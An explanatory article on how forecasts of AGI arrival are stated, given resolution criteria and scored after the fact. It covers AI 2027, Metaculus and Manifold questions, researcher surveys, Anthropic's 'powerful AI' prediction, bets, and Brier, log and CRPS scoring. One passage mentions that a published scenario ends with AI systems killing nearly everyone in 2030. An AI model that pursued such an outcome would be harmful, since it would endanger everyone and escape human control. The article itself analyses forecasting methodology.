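# How forecasts of AI timelines are evaluated, and what would count as refuting them

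## What an AI timeline forecast claims, and what it can mean to refute one

An AI timeline forecast is a published statement of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or a milestone close to it, will arrive. AGI here means AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary between forecasters. Such forecasts come from AI researchers, professional forecasters, research groups and users of online prediction platforms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that estimates from surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved from mid-century towards the near term over about five years.

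Critics regularly claim to have refuted AI timeline forecasts. Whether they have depends first on what the forecaster claimed, and forecasters rarely just say that AGI will arrive in a certain year.

### What a forecaster claims

The basic form is a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster divides 100% among the years to come and leaves a share for "much later or never". An invented example:

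| Period | Chance of arrival in that period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 25% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | |

Two figures usually summarize the whole distribution. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, here 2030. The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. A forecaster can name 2027 as the most likely year and still think there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. The median tends to be later than the mode in timeline forecasts because AGI cannot arrive before today but could take many decades, which gives the distribution a long tail of late dates.

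This happened with AI 2027, a scenario that a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding in 2027 and speed up AI research until, about a year later, they far surpass people at every cognitive task. In one of its two endings, they kill nearly everyone in 2030. Scott Alexander, who helped to write it, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had by then moved his median to 2028 but still had 2027 as his mode. Other members of the team had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Newspapers later reported that the group had pushed its prediction back. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several of these articles had compared its old modal year with newer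 medians. Its medians had moved later, but the comparison exaggerated the change.

A false detail counts for little against a scenario. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that the team tried to choose what it thought most likely on the large questions and then had to fill in details that were each improbable. Choosing the most likely event for every month would not have avoided the problem. Suppose that each month carries a 3% chance of some drastic surprise. The best guess for any single month is that nothing drastic happens, but over three years the chance of at least one surprise is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three, so a story with no surprises would probably be wrong. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, dated American limits on chip exports to China to mid-2024. They came in late 2022, but Astral Codex Ten still treats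 the scenario as a striking success.

Numerical models accompanied the story. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model starts from the length of task that AI systems could complete at the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It also uses estimates of how quickly that length doubles and what length a superhuman coder would need to reach. A computer picks random values for the uncertain quantities from ranges the forecasters chose, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this many times. The forecast is the resulting spread of dates.

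A forecast from such a model depends on the inputs and structure being about right. Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious disruption of supply chains. The two versions of the model gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028, but his "all-things-considered" median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. His all-things-considered forecast also rested on his judgement of what the model left out, so refuting the model would weaken only part of the case for it.

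Other forecasters argue that arrival by a certain date is unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, entered a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy with an estimate of 0.4%. They listed ten things that must all happen, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding a severe depression, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

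0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

They made a claim about one date, 2043, and one demanding milestone: AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is in use at scale. They expected "stunning advancements" short of that milestone, and thought it considerably more likely to be reached after 2043 than by then.

Surveys produce a different kind of forecast, because the combined result may not match any one person's view. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led surveys of published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the last with 2,778 respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent supplied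 three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance by 2047. That figure is a claim about what AI researchers expected in October 2023, which would remain true if HLMI arrived next year. It is also a claim about when HLMI will be feasible, and an early arrival would count against that claim.

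### Five meanings of "refuted"

When people call a forecast refuted, they may mean that the predicted event did not happen, or that an event the forecaster ruled out did. This everyday meaning works well for flat statements. If somebody wrote that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025, and it did not, they were wrong. A probabilistic forecast is harder to refute, because a single outcome strictly contradicts only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, the scenario in AI 2027 will be false, but Lifland's April 2025 forecast, which had a median of 2030, will not be contradicted.

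Calling a forecast refuted can also mean that its probabilities proved poor. Forecasters who keep giving 90% to things that happen half the time have done badly, even though no single miss contradicts them, and formulas called scoring rules can measure how badly. A single forecast can also do badly if it gave almost no chance to what then happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, and they report that the judges of the Open Philanthropy contest put AGI by that year at between about 10% and 45%. If transformative AGI arrives in time, even the most doubtful judge will have given it about 25 times the probability that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, and their forecast will score much worse. If it doesn't, their forecast will score only slightly better, because the judges also thought that outcome more likely.

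A third way to refute a forecast is to show that its argument has a false premise, that a step does not follow, or that the code does something its authors did not intend. Lifland and Jurkovic added a note in December 2025 about a coding error that had shifted one of their model's medians by about nine months. Finding such an error removes support for a date without supplying evidence for another. A reader who accepts the criticism goes back to whatever they would have believed without the argument, which might be an earlier or later date.

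Authors can also withdraw a forecast, but withdrawal can be hard to tell from revision. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 when the scenario came out that April, and the end of 2030 by January 2026. Although his median had changed, the group still held, as it had in April 2025, that AGI might come soon and that nobody could confidently name the year. Those were the claims it cared most about, and full withdrawal would mean giving them up. After a revision, anyone can still score the earlier forecast as it stood on the day of publication.

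Finally, people call a forecast refuted when experts have rejected it. Showing this requires evidence that the experts considered the forecast and rejected it, since they can hold a different opinion without having seen it. The researchers who answered Grace's survey expected HLMI much later than AI 2027 forecasts a comparable milestone, but they answered eighteen months before AI 2027 appeared, so they cannot have evaluated its argument.

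A forecast can easily be refuted in one of these senses and not in another. Imagine an analyst who writes that AGI will probably arrive by 2035, because computer chips will match the processing power of the brain in 2034. A critic finds that she misread a chart by a factor of a thousand. Experts side with the critic, and the analyst withdraws her paper. Then, in 2034, a company builds AGI by a method that doesn't depend on matching the brain's processing power. Everyone was right to reject the argument, but AGI still arrived when the analyst had said it probably would. The reverse also happens, because a forecaster with excellent reasons for giving events a 90% probability should still expect one in ten of them not to occur.

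### Why it is hard to settle

Under any one definition, AGI will arrive for the first time once or not at all, so its forecasters can't check their probabilities as weather forecasters do, by counting how often it rained on days when they gave a 70% chance of rain. This is central to what Sarma and colleagues call the calibration problem (calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen). No AGI forecasts have resolved, so they can't yet show who is good at making them. Older predictions of AI's progress are a poor substitute, since most were informal and had vague targets. The review cites an analysis of 95 of them in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. A good record on short, well-specified questions is some evidence of skill, but nobody has been able to check whether that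 skill carries over to questions like when AGI will arrive.

People also disagree about what would count as the event. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) describes a term that once belonged to technical papers and whose meaning has since become looser. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Specialists disputed the announcement in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). If Brockman is right, a forecaster who in 2020 gave AGI a tiny chance before 2030 has already done badly, but that forecast has not yet failed if AGI means the milestone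 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, which requires cheap AI at work across nearly the whole economy.

One way to avoid the dispute is to name a judge in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when more than half of a standing panel would agree that AGI exists, under a written definition covering the share of non-physical work and its cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. A panel vote can settle that question on a known date, but the panel may not agree until some time after AGI first exists.

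## Fixing the milestone, the date, the probability and the judge

Every autumn Nathan Benaich, of the investment firm Air Street Capital, publishes a State of AI Report with predictions for the next twelve months, and he grades them a year later. The last prediction in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich did not define AGI, which leaves him nothing to grade the prediction against. Benaich is otherwise stricter with himself than most forecasters. He marked two of his ten predictions from the year before right, five partly right and three wrong. He also holds that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, not just the easiest, but he can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027" because it states no conditions.

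Before "AGI 2027" can be wrong, it needs a milestone, a deadline, a probability and written rules for settling it, which forecasters call resolution criteria. An invented version might read:

> There is a 30% chance that by 31 December 2027 at least three of five named researchers will agree that one AI system can do 90% of remote office tasks as well as an experienced employee, at no greater cost. The researchers may rely only on public demonstrations and on tests run by outsiders. If governments halt the training of new models for six months or more before then, this forecast is void.

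Without the 30%, readers can't tell whether the forecaster thinks the event is unlikely or nearly certain, or how much a miss should count against him. The deadline applies to the researchers' vote, so a system that a company finishes in December 2027 and keeps secret would not count. A forecaster who wants to count such a system has to say so and wait longer for the answer.

A forecast's conditions are its easiest part to abuse. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that no deliberate slowdown would happen, so a slowdown would leave their forecast untested. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included the chance of a severe depression in their calculation, so if a depression delayed AGI past 2043, their low probability would have been right. Both methods are legitimate if the forecaster chooses one in advance. A condition added after the deadline changes the forecast, and one as loose as "if nothing disrupts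 progress" would excuse almost any failure.

### Competing milestones

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, hosts two of the best-known AGI questions. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would pass four tests:

- a Turing test, in which judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell them apart, at the standard for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition
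- a set of sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with common sense, with a score of 90%
- the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with a score in the top quarter
- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, exploring all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

In October 2025 the forecasters' central estimate was 17 October 2027. By February 2026 Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school counted three of the four tests as passed, with only the Atari game left, Blockchain News reported. His count is open to dispute because the Loebner Prize has not run since 2019, and Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous". One system must also pass all four tests, so successes by different models can't be combined. The question could stay open even while AI does much of the world's office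 work, if nobody has trained a suitable system to play the 1984 Atari game.

Metaculus's "strong" question sets a harder test. Its text is copied in *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Manifold, a site where users trade play money on predictions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine, have the robotic skill to assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, score highly on a broad exam of academic and professional subjects, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also be integrated enough to explain its answers or report on the model car as it builds it. The central estimate was June 2033 in October 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* gives April 2033 for late February 2026, and Longterm Wiki's copy from mid-March gives September 2032.

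That question's criteria have changed. The older wording, which Manifold's copy still uses, requires at least 75% in every exam subject and a 90% average. By February 2026, Metaculus required only the average. Manifold promises to settle its market by the same criteria as Metaculus, but a system that averaged 95% and scored 70% in one subject would meet the newer exam rule and fail the older one.

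The strong question can resolve in three ways, and whichever happens first counts. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every criterion, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would do so, or the question's author and two experts of his choice can decide by majority vote. The second way lets a company with an interest in the answer influence it. But Brockman's remark that "we're there" would not suffice, because he did not say that GPT-6 Astra could build a model car, which is one of the criteria.

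A system might also meet every criterion and still not seem like AGI. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* describes its creator's worry that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, could pass. Traders gave a 76% chance that he would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, though the market had only seven traders.

Other forecasters define their milestones by the work that AI can do:

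| Milestone | What it takes | What makes it hard to settle |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, in the surveys of AI researchers | Unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Nobody will test every task, and the machines need not be in use |
| AGI, for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI outdoes specialists in the top 10% of their field at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person | Most of the panel has to agree |
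| Automated Coder, from the AI Futures Project | AI can take over the coding at an AI company | Most of the evidence is inside the company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, also from the AI Futures Project | AI does the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | Good research is harder to recognize than working code |

The two milestones from the AI Futures Project could arrive long before the other two, since an AI that writes all of a company's code may be unable to run a hospital's accounts or argue a case. In Lee's comparison, Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder is 2028, while the Institute's panel has a median of 2050 for AGI. That 22-year gap reflects both disagreement about the future and the difference between the two milestones. Survey medians also move by decades when the question changes from what machines could do to what they have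 taken over. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment article published in Nature in February 2026, argues that AI does. It begins with a common informal definition: a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Such a system, they argue, does not have to be perfect, master every field, work as a brain does or surpass people. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem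 solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. The article credits the best language models with the first two levels, and Chen, Belkin and colleagues think we would call a person intelligent on much weaker evidence.

Some critics argue that a machine's behaviour is not enough to show that it is intelligent. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin recalls the old objection that a table listing a good reply to every possible typed message would pass any conversational test, though nobody would call it intelligent. He argues that we infer intelligence from other people's behaviour partly because we know that they are people, and we know that computers are not. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, adds that engineers can already explain what a language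 model does by its training to predict the next piece of text, so they don't need to assume that it understands. A second letter, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), raises the related worry that behavioural tests reward pattern matching.

These objections matter less for forecasts than they might seem to. If Maudlin's table could do every job better and more cheaply than people, HLMI would have arrived, even if no one thought the table had a mind. Vannacci's standard would be very hard to write into a forecast. He would accept that a system was AGI only on evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour, and it is difficult to see how a machine designed by people could ever provide that evidence.

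Daniel Story's objection on Daily Nous bears more directly on resolution criteria. He says the article starts by defining intelligence by what humans can do, but answers objections about bodies and movement by saying that a disembodied alien could be intelligent too. Such an alien may be intelligent, but it would still lack some of the abilities in the original definition. The article also concedes that no "bright line" test exists and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. Even if that is true of intelligence, a dated forecast needs a threshold, so anyone who uses the article to grade "AGI 2027" will have to choose one.

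Commercial claims add a conflict of interest. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many definitions come from the companies that build the models, and that each company's definition tends to reflect what its own model does best. When Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, criticizes both men. Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes as the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. In this dispute, however, he used the ten requirements of a bet he had offered, which are much harder to meet. Several of them, in Forrester's view, look more like superintelligence. HLMI requires machines to outperform every human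 worker. A forecaster who writes only "AGI" could later claim to have meant either HLMI or the well-educated adult standard, depending on which suits the outcome.

### Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI"

In a March 2025 post about its advice to the White House, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The company made a weaker claim in the advice itself, writing that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more cautious still in an earlier essay, where he allowed that powerful AI might take much longer.

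Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gathered these statements in late 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and tried to turn them into something that could fail. Amodei had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, able to work alone on tasks that take weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt inferred that such a system could do three things:

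- automate AI research and development completely or almost completely
- do the same for the remote scientific work of nearly any single company in most relevant fields
- automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not all at once, for lack of computing power

He read "early 2027" as the first third of the year but allowed Anthropic the first half. He put the probability at about 50%, because "we expect" suggests more than that and "could" suggests less. He wrote that the prediction would be clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously seemed incapable of any of the three.

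The word "any" makes the prediction ambiguous. If AI can run AI research by then but can't replace most office workers, the prediction is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Greenblatt gives most weight to AI research, partly because employees of AI companies should find it easy to tell whether their own work has been automated. Outsiders might have to wait to find out, particularly if a company keeps its best system to itself, and the people best placed to judge would then be colleagues of the people who made the prediction.

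Greenblatt himself put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He relied mainly on data from the research group METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans. METR's trend pointed to tasks of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, but powerful AI by March 2027 would require much more. Greenblatt worked backwards by compressing the story in AI 2027 to 60% of its length, and concluded that AI would have to automate research engineering fully, or nearly so, by December 2026. He also doubted that the remaining steps would be quick. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times faster, overall AI progress might speed up by only about 70%, because research depends on more than engineering.

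He acknowledged reasons to trust the trend less. AI had been doing serious software engineering on its own for only about a year and a half, so the record was short, and a researcher who looks for a tidy trend may find one by chance. He said he would raise his probability from 6% to perhaps 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers about three times faster and usually finishing several-week tasks.

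In early December 2026 Anthropic's prediction is still open, with almost seven months left before Greenblatt's cut-off. One of Amodei's shorter-term predictions has already failed. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Advances they expected within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen, while most other forecasters had underestimated progress. Anthropic could therefore miss its date and still be closer than people who thought powerful AI was decades away. Greenblatt also thinks that one miss should not discredit Anthropic, though he wants the company to admit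 the miss.

### Prizes, wagers and markets

Greenblatt had to reconstruct Anthropic's terms afterwards. Some people have fixed the test first, and their experience shows how much can still go wrong.

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind about AI. It put the chance of AGI by January 2043 at 20%, and promised large sums for work that moved its estimate below 10% or above 45%. The thresholds were clear, but winning depended on persuading the judges, which a bad argument might do and a good one might not. Only the judges could know whether their estimate had crossed a threshold, and they worked for the organisation that would have to pay. FTX collapsed that November, before the contest ended, and the Fund never awarded the prizes.

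Open Philanthropy, which ran the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered, dropped the thresholds. In 2023 its judges rewarded essays mainly for how much they informed the panel's thinking. One of the two first prizes went to an argument that interest rates would be higher if investors expected AGI soon. An essay can inform a judge without changing her estimate, so the award is not evidence that the panel came to expect AGI later. Failing to win a prize also did not mean that an entry had been refuted.

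The researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast AI would improve, and they chose a test that could be settled without persuading anyone. In 2022 they recorded their probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. A gold medal was therefore at least twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. A failure would have favoured Christiano only slightly, since he gave it a probability of roughly 92% and Yudkowsky roughly 84%.

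Even this wager needed interpreting. Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged success. Traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. One feared that a forecaster would admit he had lost under the bet's exact terms but claim to have been right in spirit. Christiano settled the matter by commenting that the AI had to exist before the olympiad it entered, which also ensured that it could not have trained on the answers. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger. The result favours Yudkowsky's view of the pace of progress, by a factor of two or somewhat more. It doesn't show when AGI will arrive, because neither man had stated how much sooner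 he would expect AGI after a gold medal.

Manifold lets anyone create a market and, in most cases, judge it. The market's price then reflects what traders expect the judge to decide, which may differ from what they expect to happen. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* described AGI as able to do any intellectual task a person can, and said he would follow the general consensus on details. According to one trader, he later left the site. The trader thought the price had fallen because moderators would be more cautious. The moderators now use another market as a guide. Traders gave AGI only a 3% chance even after someone posted the Nature article there as an argument for "yes".

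Appointing experts doesn't remove the difficulty. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied on the agreement of "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. A judge can also replace the claim with one that is easier to settle. AI 2027 describes an AI that can do everything taught in a computer science degree. The creator of Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* decided to count this as true only if there was an established consensus that AI could fully replace a junior software engineer. A junior engineer also has to work with colleagues and learn a company's code, so the original claim could be true while the market resolves "no".

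Scott Alexander complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that people constantly game resolution criteria on prediction markets and Metaculus. Careful wording helps prevent this, but someone still has to carry out the test. In Manifold's *AGI When?*, which supplies the date for the site's large AGI clock, people forecast when an AI that can pass a demanding Turing test will exist. Unless somebody holds such a test, the judge will have to guess whether an AI would pass it.

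## Scoring a forecast once its date has passed

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, agree on a definition of AGI, a judge and a deadline of 31 December 2027. A gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by then, and B gives it 5%. The deadline passes without AGI, and B's supporters say this refutes A's forecast.

The fact that AGI did not arrive by the date doesn't strictly contradict A's forecast, which gave that outcome a 70% chance. AGI's arrival wouldn't have strictly contradicted B's forecast either, since B gave it a 5% chance. More trials don't change this. Even a thousand heads in a row don't strictly contradict the claim that a coin is fair, because a fair coin can produce them.

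### Treating the improbable as impossible

The philosopher Karl Popper held that observations must be able to refute a scientific theory. Hypotheses about probabilities troubled him because no observation can contradict them, yet physicists use probabilities constantly and reject hypotheses about them. He answered that physicists decide, as a rule of method, to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) quotes his worry about that decision, "Where are we to draw the line?", and reports that no answer is universally accepted.

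Popper accepted that rare events happen. A physicist who once saw all the air in a jar gather in one half could put that down to chance, but not if she could reproduce it at will. Nobody can repeat the first arrival of AGI, so this version of the rule helps little with timeline forecasts.

A low threshold is also not enough by itself. If you toss a fair coin a million times, the chance of exactly 500,000 heads is only about 0.0008, yet no result fits the hypothesis of a fair coin better. Similarly, a forecaster who spreads her probability of AGI arriving evenly over 100 months gives each month 1%, so a rule against 1% events would refute her whichever month it came. The philosopher Donald Gillies, building on the work of the statistician Ronald Fisher, proposed choosing in advance a set of results that are improbable together and also improbable compared with the rest. For the coin, the set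 could be all counts of heads more than 1,300 away from 500,000, which a fair coin produces less than 1% of the time. The physicist David Deutsch describes the consequence of failing such a test more cautiously. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) quotes him as writing that if frequencies fail a test of this kind, "a scientific problem should be deemed to exist".

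Suppose that A and B accept such a rule in 2026, with the line at 5%. AGI by the deadline would refute B. Neither outcome could refute A, who gave each at least a 30% chance, and any forecaster could avoid refutation by staying between 6% and 94%. With the line at 1%, neither outcome could refute B either. The statistician Jerzy Neyman and the philosopher Michael Redhead both objected that there is no reason to treat any one such convention as correct, and that competing conventions can give conflicting results for every sample.

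*From Observations to Hypotheses* makes the more basic objection that improbable results differ in kind from impossible ones, and a hypothesis that made a result improbable may still be true. Its example is an HIV test that occasionally gives a healthy person a positive result. To use invented figures, if this happens to one healthy person in 500, and one person in 10,000 has the virus, then about 20 healthy people and one infected person in 10,000 will test positive. Most people who test positive are therefore healthy, even though a positive result is very improbable for a healthy person. To judge a hypothesis by an improbable result, we also need to know how probable its rivals made that result and how plausible those rivals were to begin with.

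### Scoring a single probability

Scoring rules do without a line between refuted and unrefuted. They grade each forecast by a formula, and the two best-known formulas for a yes-or-no event are short:

- The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
- The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened.

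Both are penalties, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the log score, whatever happens. A and B would score as follows:

| Outcome | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | A's log score | B's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the end of 2027 | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| AGI by the end of 2027 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 3.00 |

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, class both formulas as strictly proper. This means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty only by stating the probability she believes. If she believes p but announces x, her expected Brier score is

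p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

and the right-hand side is smallest when x equals p. Other formulas can reward dishonesty. Suppose that the penalty were simply the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. A, who believes 30%, would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 0%.

Marking forecasts as right or wrong has a different fault. Usually, any probability above 50% counts as a "yes" and any below it as a "no". *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that forecasts on the same side of 50% then get the same score. A's 30% and B's 5% would both count as "no", so both would be marked wrong if the event happened and right if it didn't.

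The Brier and log scores differ most for extreme forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI by 2043 a chance of 0.4%. If it arrives in time, their Brier score will be 0.992 and their log score 5.5. Had they said 0.04%, their Brier score would be hardly any worse, at 0.999, but their log score would be 7.8. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) mentions an old criticism of the log score, that it has no upper limit and is very sensitive to small changes in the forecast. That sensitivity is often useful for AGI forecasts, since one chance in 20 of an early arrival is very different from one in 1,000, but it also means that one careless 0% can ruin an otherwise excellent record.

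### What a passed deadline is worth

The likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave an outcome divided by the probability the other gave it, measures how strongly that outcome favours one over the other. If AGI does not arrive by the 2027 deadline, the ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36 in B's favour. If it does arrive by then, the ratio is 0.30/0.05, or 6 in A's favour. The difference between their log scores is the logarithm of this ratio. A reader who initially thought A and B equally likely to be the better guide would put 58% on B if the deadline passed without AGI, and 86% on A if AGI arrived in time.

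The log score is fair to both forecasters, even though one outcome would be stronger evidence than the other. Judging by their own probabilities, A and B should each expect to get the better score. B should expect this because B considers its small gain likely enough to outweigh the risk of a larger loss.

If a forecaster's median date for AGI passes without AGI, that is always weak evidence against her forecast. She gave a 50% chance that AGI would not arrive by then, and no rival can have given more than 100%, so the evidence can favor a rival's forecast over hers by at most a factor of two. The factor can reach 20 only once the date passes by which she was 95% sure AGI would have arrived, and many forecasters are never that sure. Lifland's 80% interval for the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, which leaves about 10% or more for dates after 2050. If 2050 ends without a superhuman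 coder, that will count against his forecast by a factor of roughly ten at most.

A forecaster who confidently says "not soon" faces the opposite risk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast could fail on any day until the end of 2043, but it can't come true before then. If transformative AGI arrives in 2032, they will have done very badly eleven years before their deadline. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2043, the result will favour them by a factor of only about 1.11 over the most doubtful of the Open Philanthropy judges and 1.81 over the least doubtful. An arrival would favour the least doubtful judge over them by a factor of more than 100.

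### Distributions over dates

When a forecaster publishes a whole distribution over dates, the log score depends only on the probability given to the year in which the event happens. It doesn't measure how close the rest of the distribution was to that year. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2030 and that two forecasters had each given that year 10%. One put the remaining 90% on 2031, and the other put it on 2050. Both get a log score of 2.30, although the first forecaster was much closer.

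The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the distance into account. Plot the forecaster's running total, F(t), which is her probability that AGI will have arrived by date t. Then plot what happened, as a line that stays at 0 until AGI arrives and jumps to 1 on that date. The CRPS squares the gap between the two lines at each moment and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

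where H(t) is 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that it generalizes the Brier score. With yearly figures, it is the sum of the Brier scores for "AGI by the end of 2027", "AGI by the end of 2028" and so on. The forecaster who favoured 2031 has a gap only at the end of 2030, when her running total was 10% and AGI had already arrived, so she scores 0.9², or 0.81. The one who favoured 2050 has the same gap at the end of 20 successive years and scores 16.2. For somebody who names a single date with complete confidence, the CRPS is just the number of years by which she missed.

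For AGI forecasts, the scorer has to fix a last year in advance, such as 2050, and ignore everything after it. Otherwise, if a forecaster gives "never" a 20% probability, her penalty would grow by 0.04 every year after AGI arrives, indefinitely, because her cumulative probability never rises above 80%.

When a year ends without AGI, the forecaster also has to reassign the probability she had given to that year. If she has learned nothing else, she crosses out the dates that have gone and divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 100% again. Statisticians call this renormalizing. In this invented example, the forecaster spreads her 25% for 2031 to 2040 evenly over the decade:

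| Period | Original forecast | If 2027 ends without AGI | If 2030 ends without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | | |
| 2028 | 15% | 19% | |
| 2029 | 10% | 12.5% | |
| 2030 | 10% | 12.5% | |
| 2031 to 2040 | 25% | 31% | 56% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| Median | 2030 | 2032 | 2039 |

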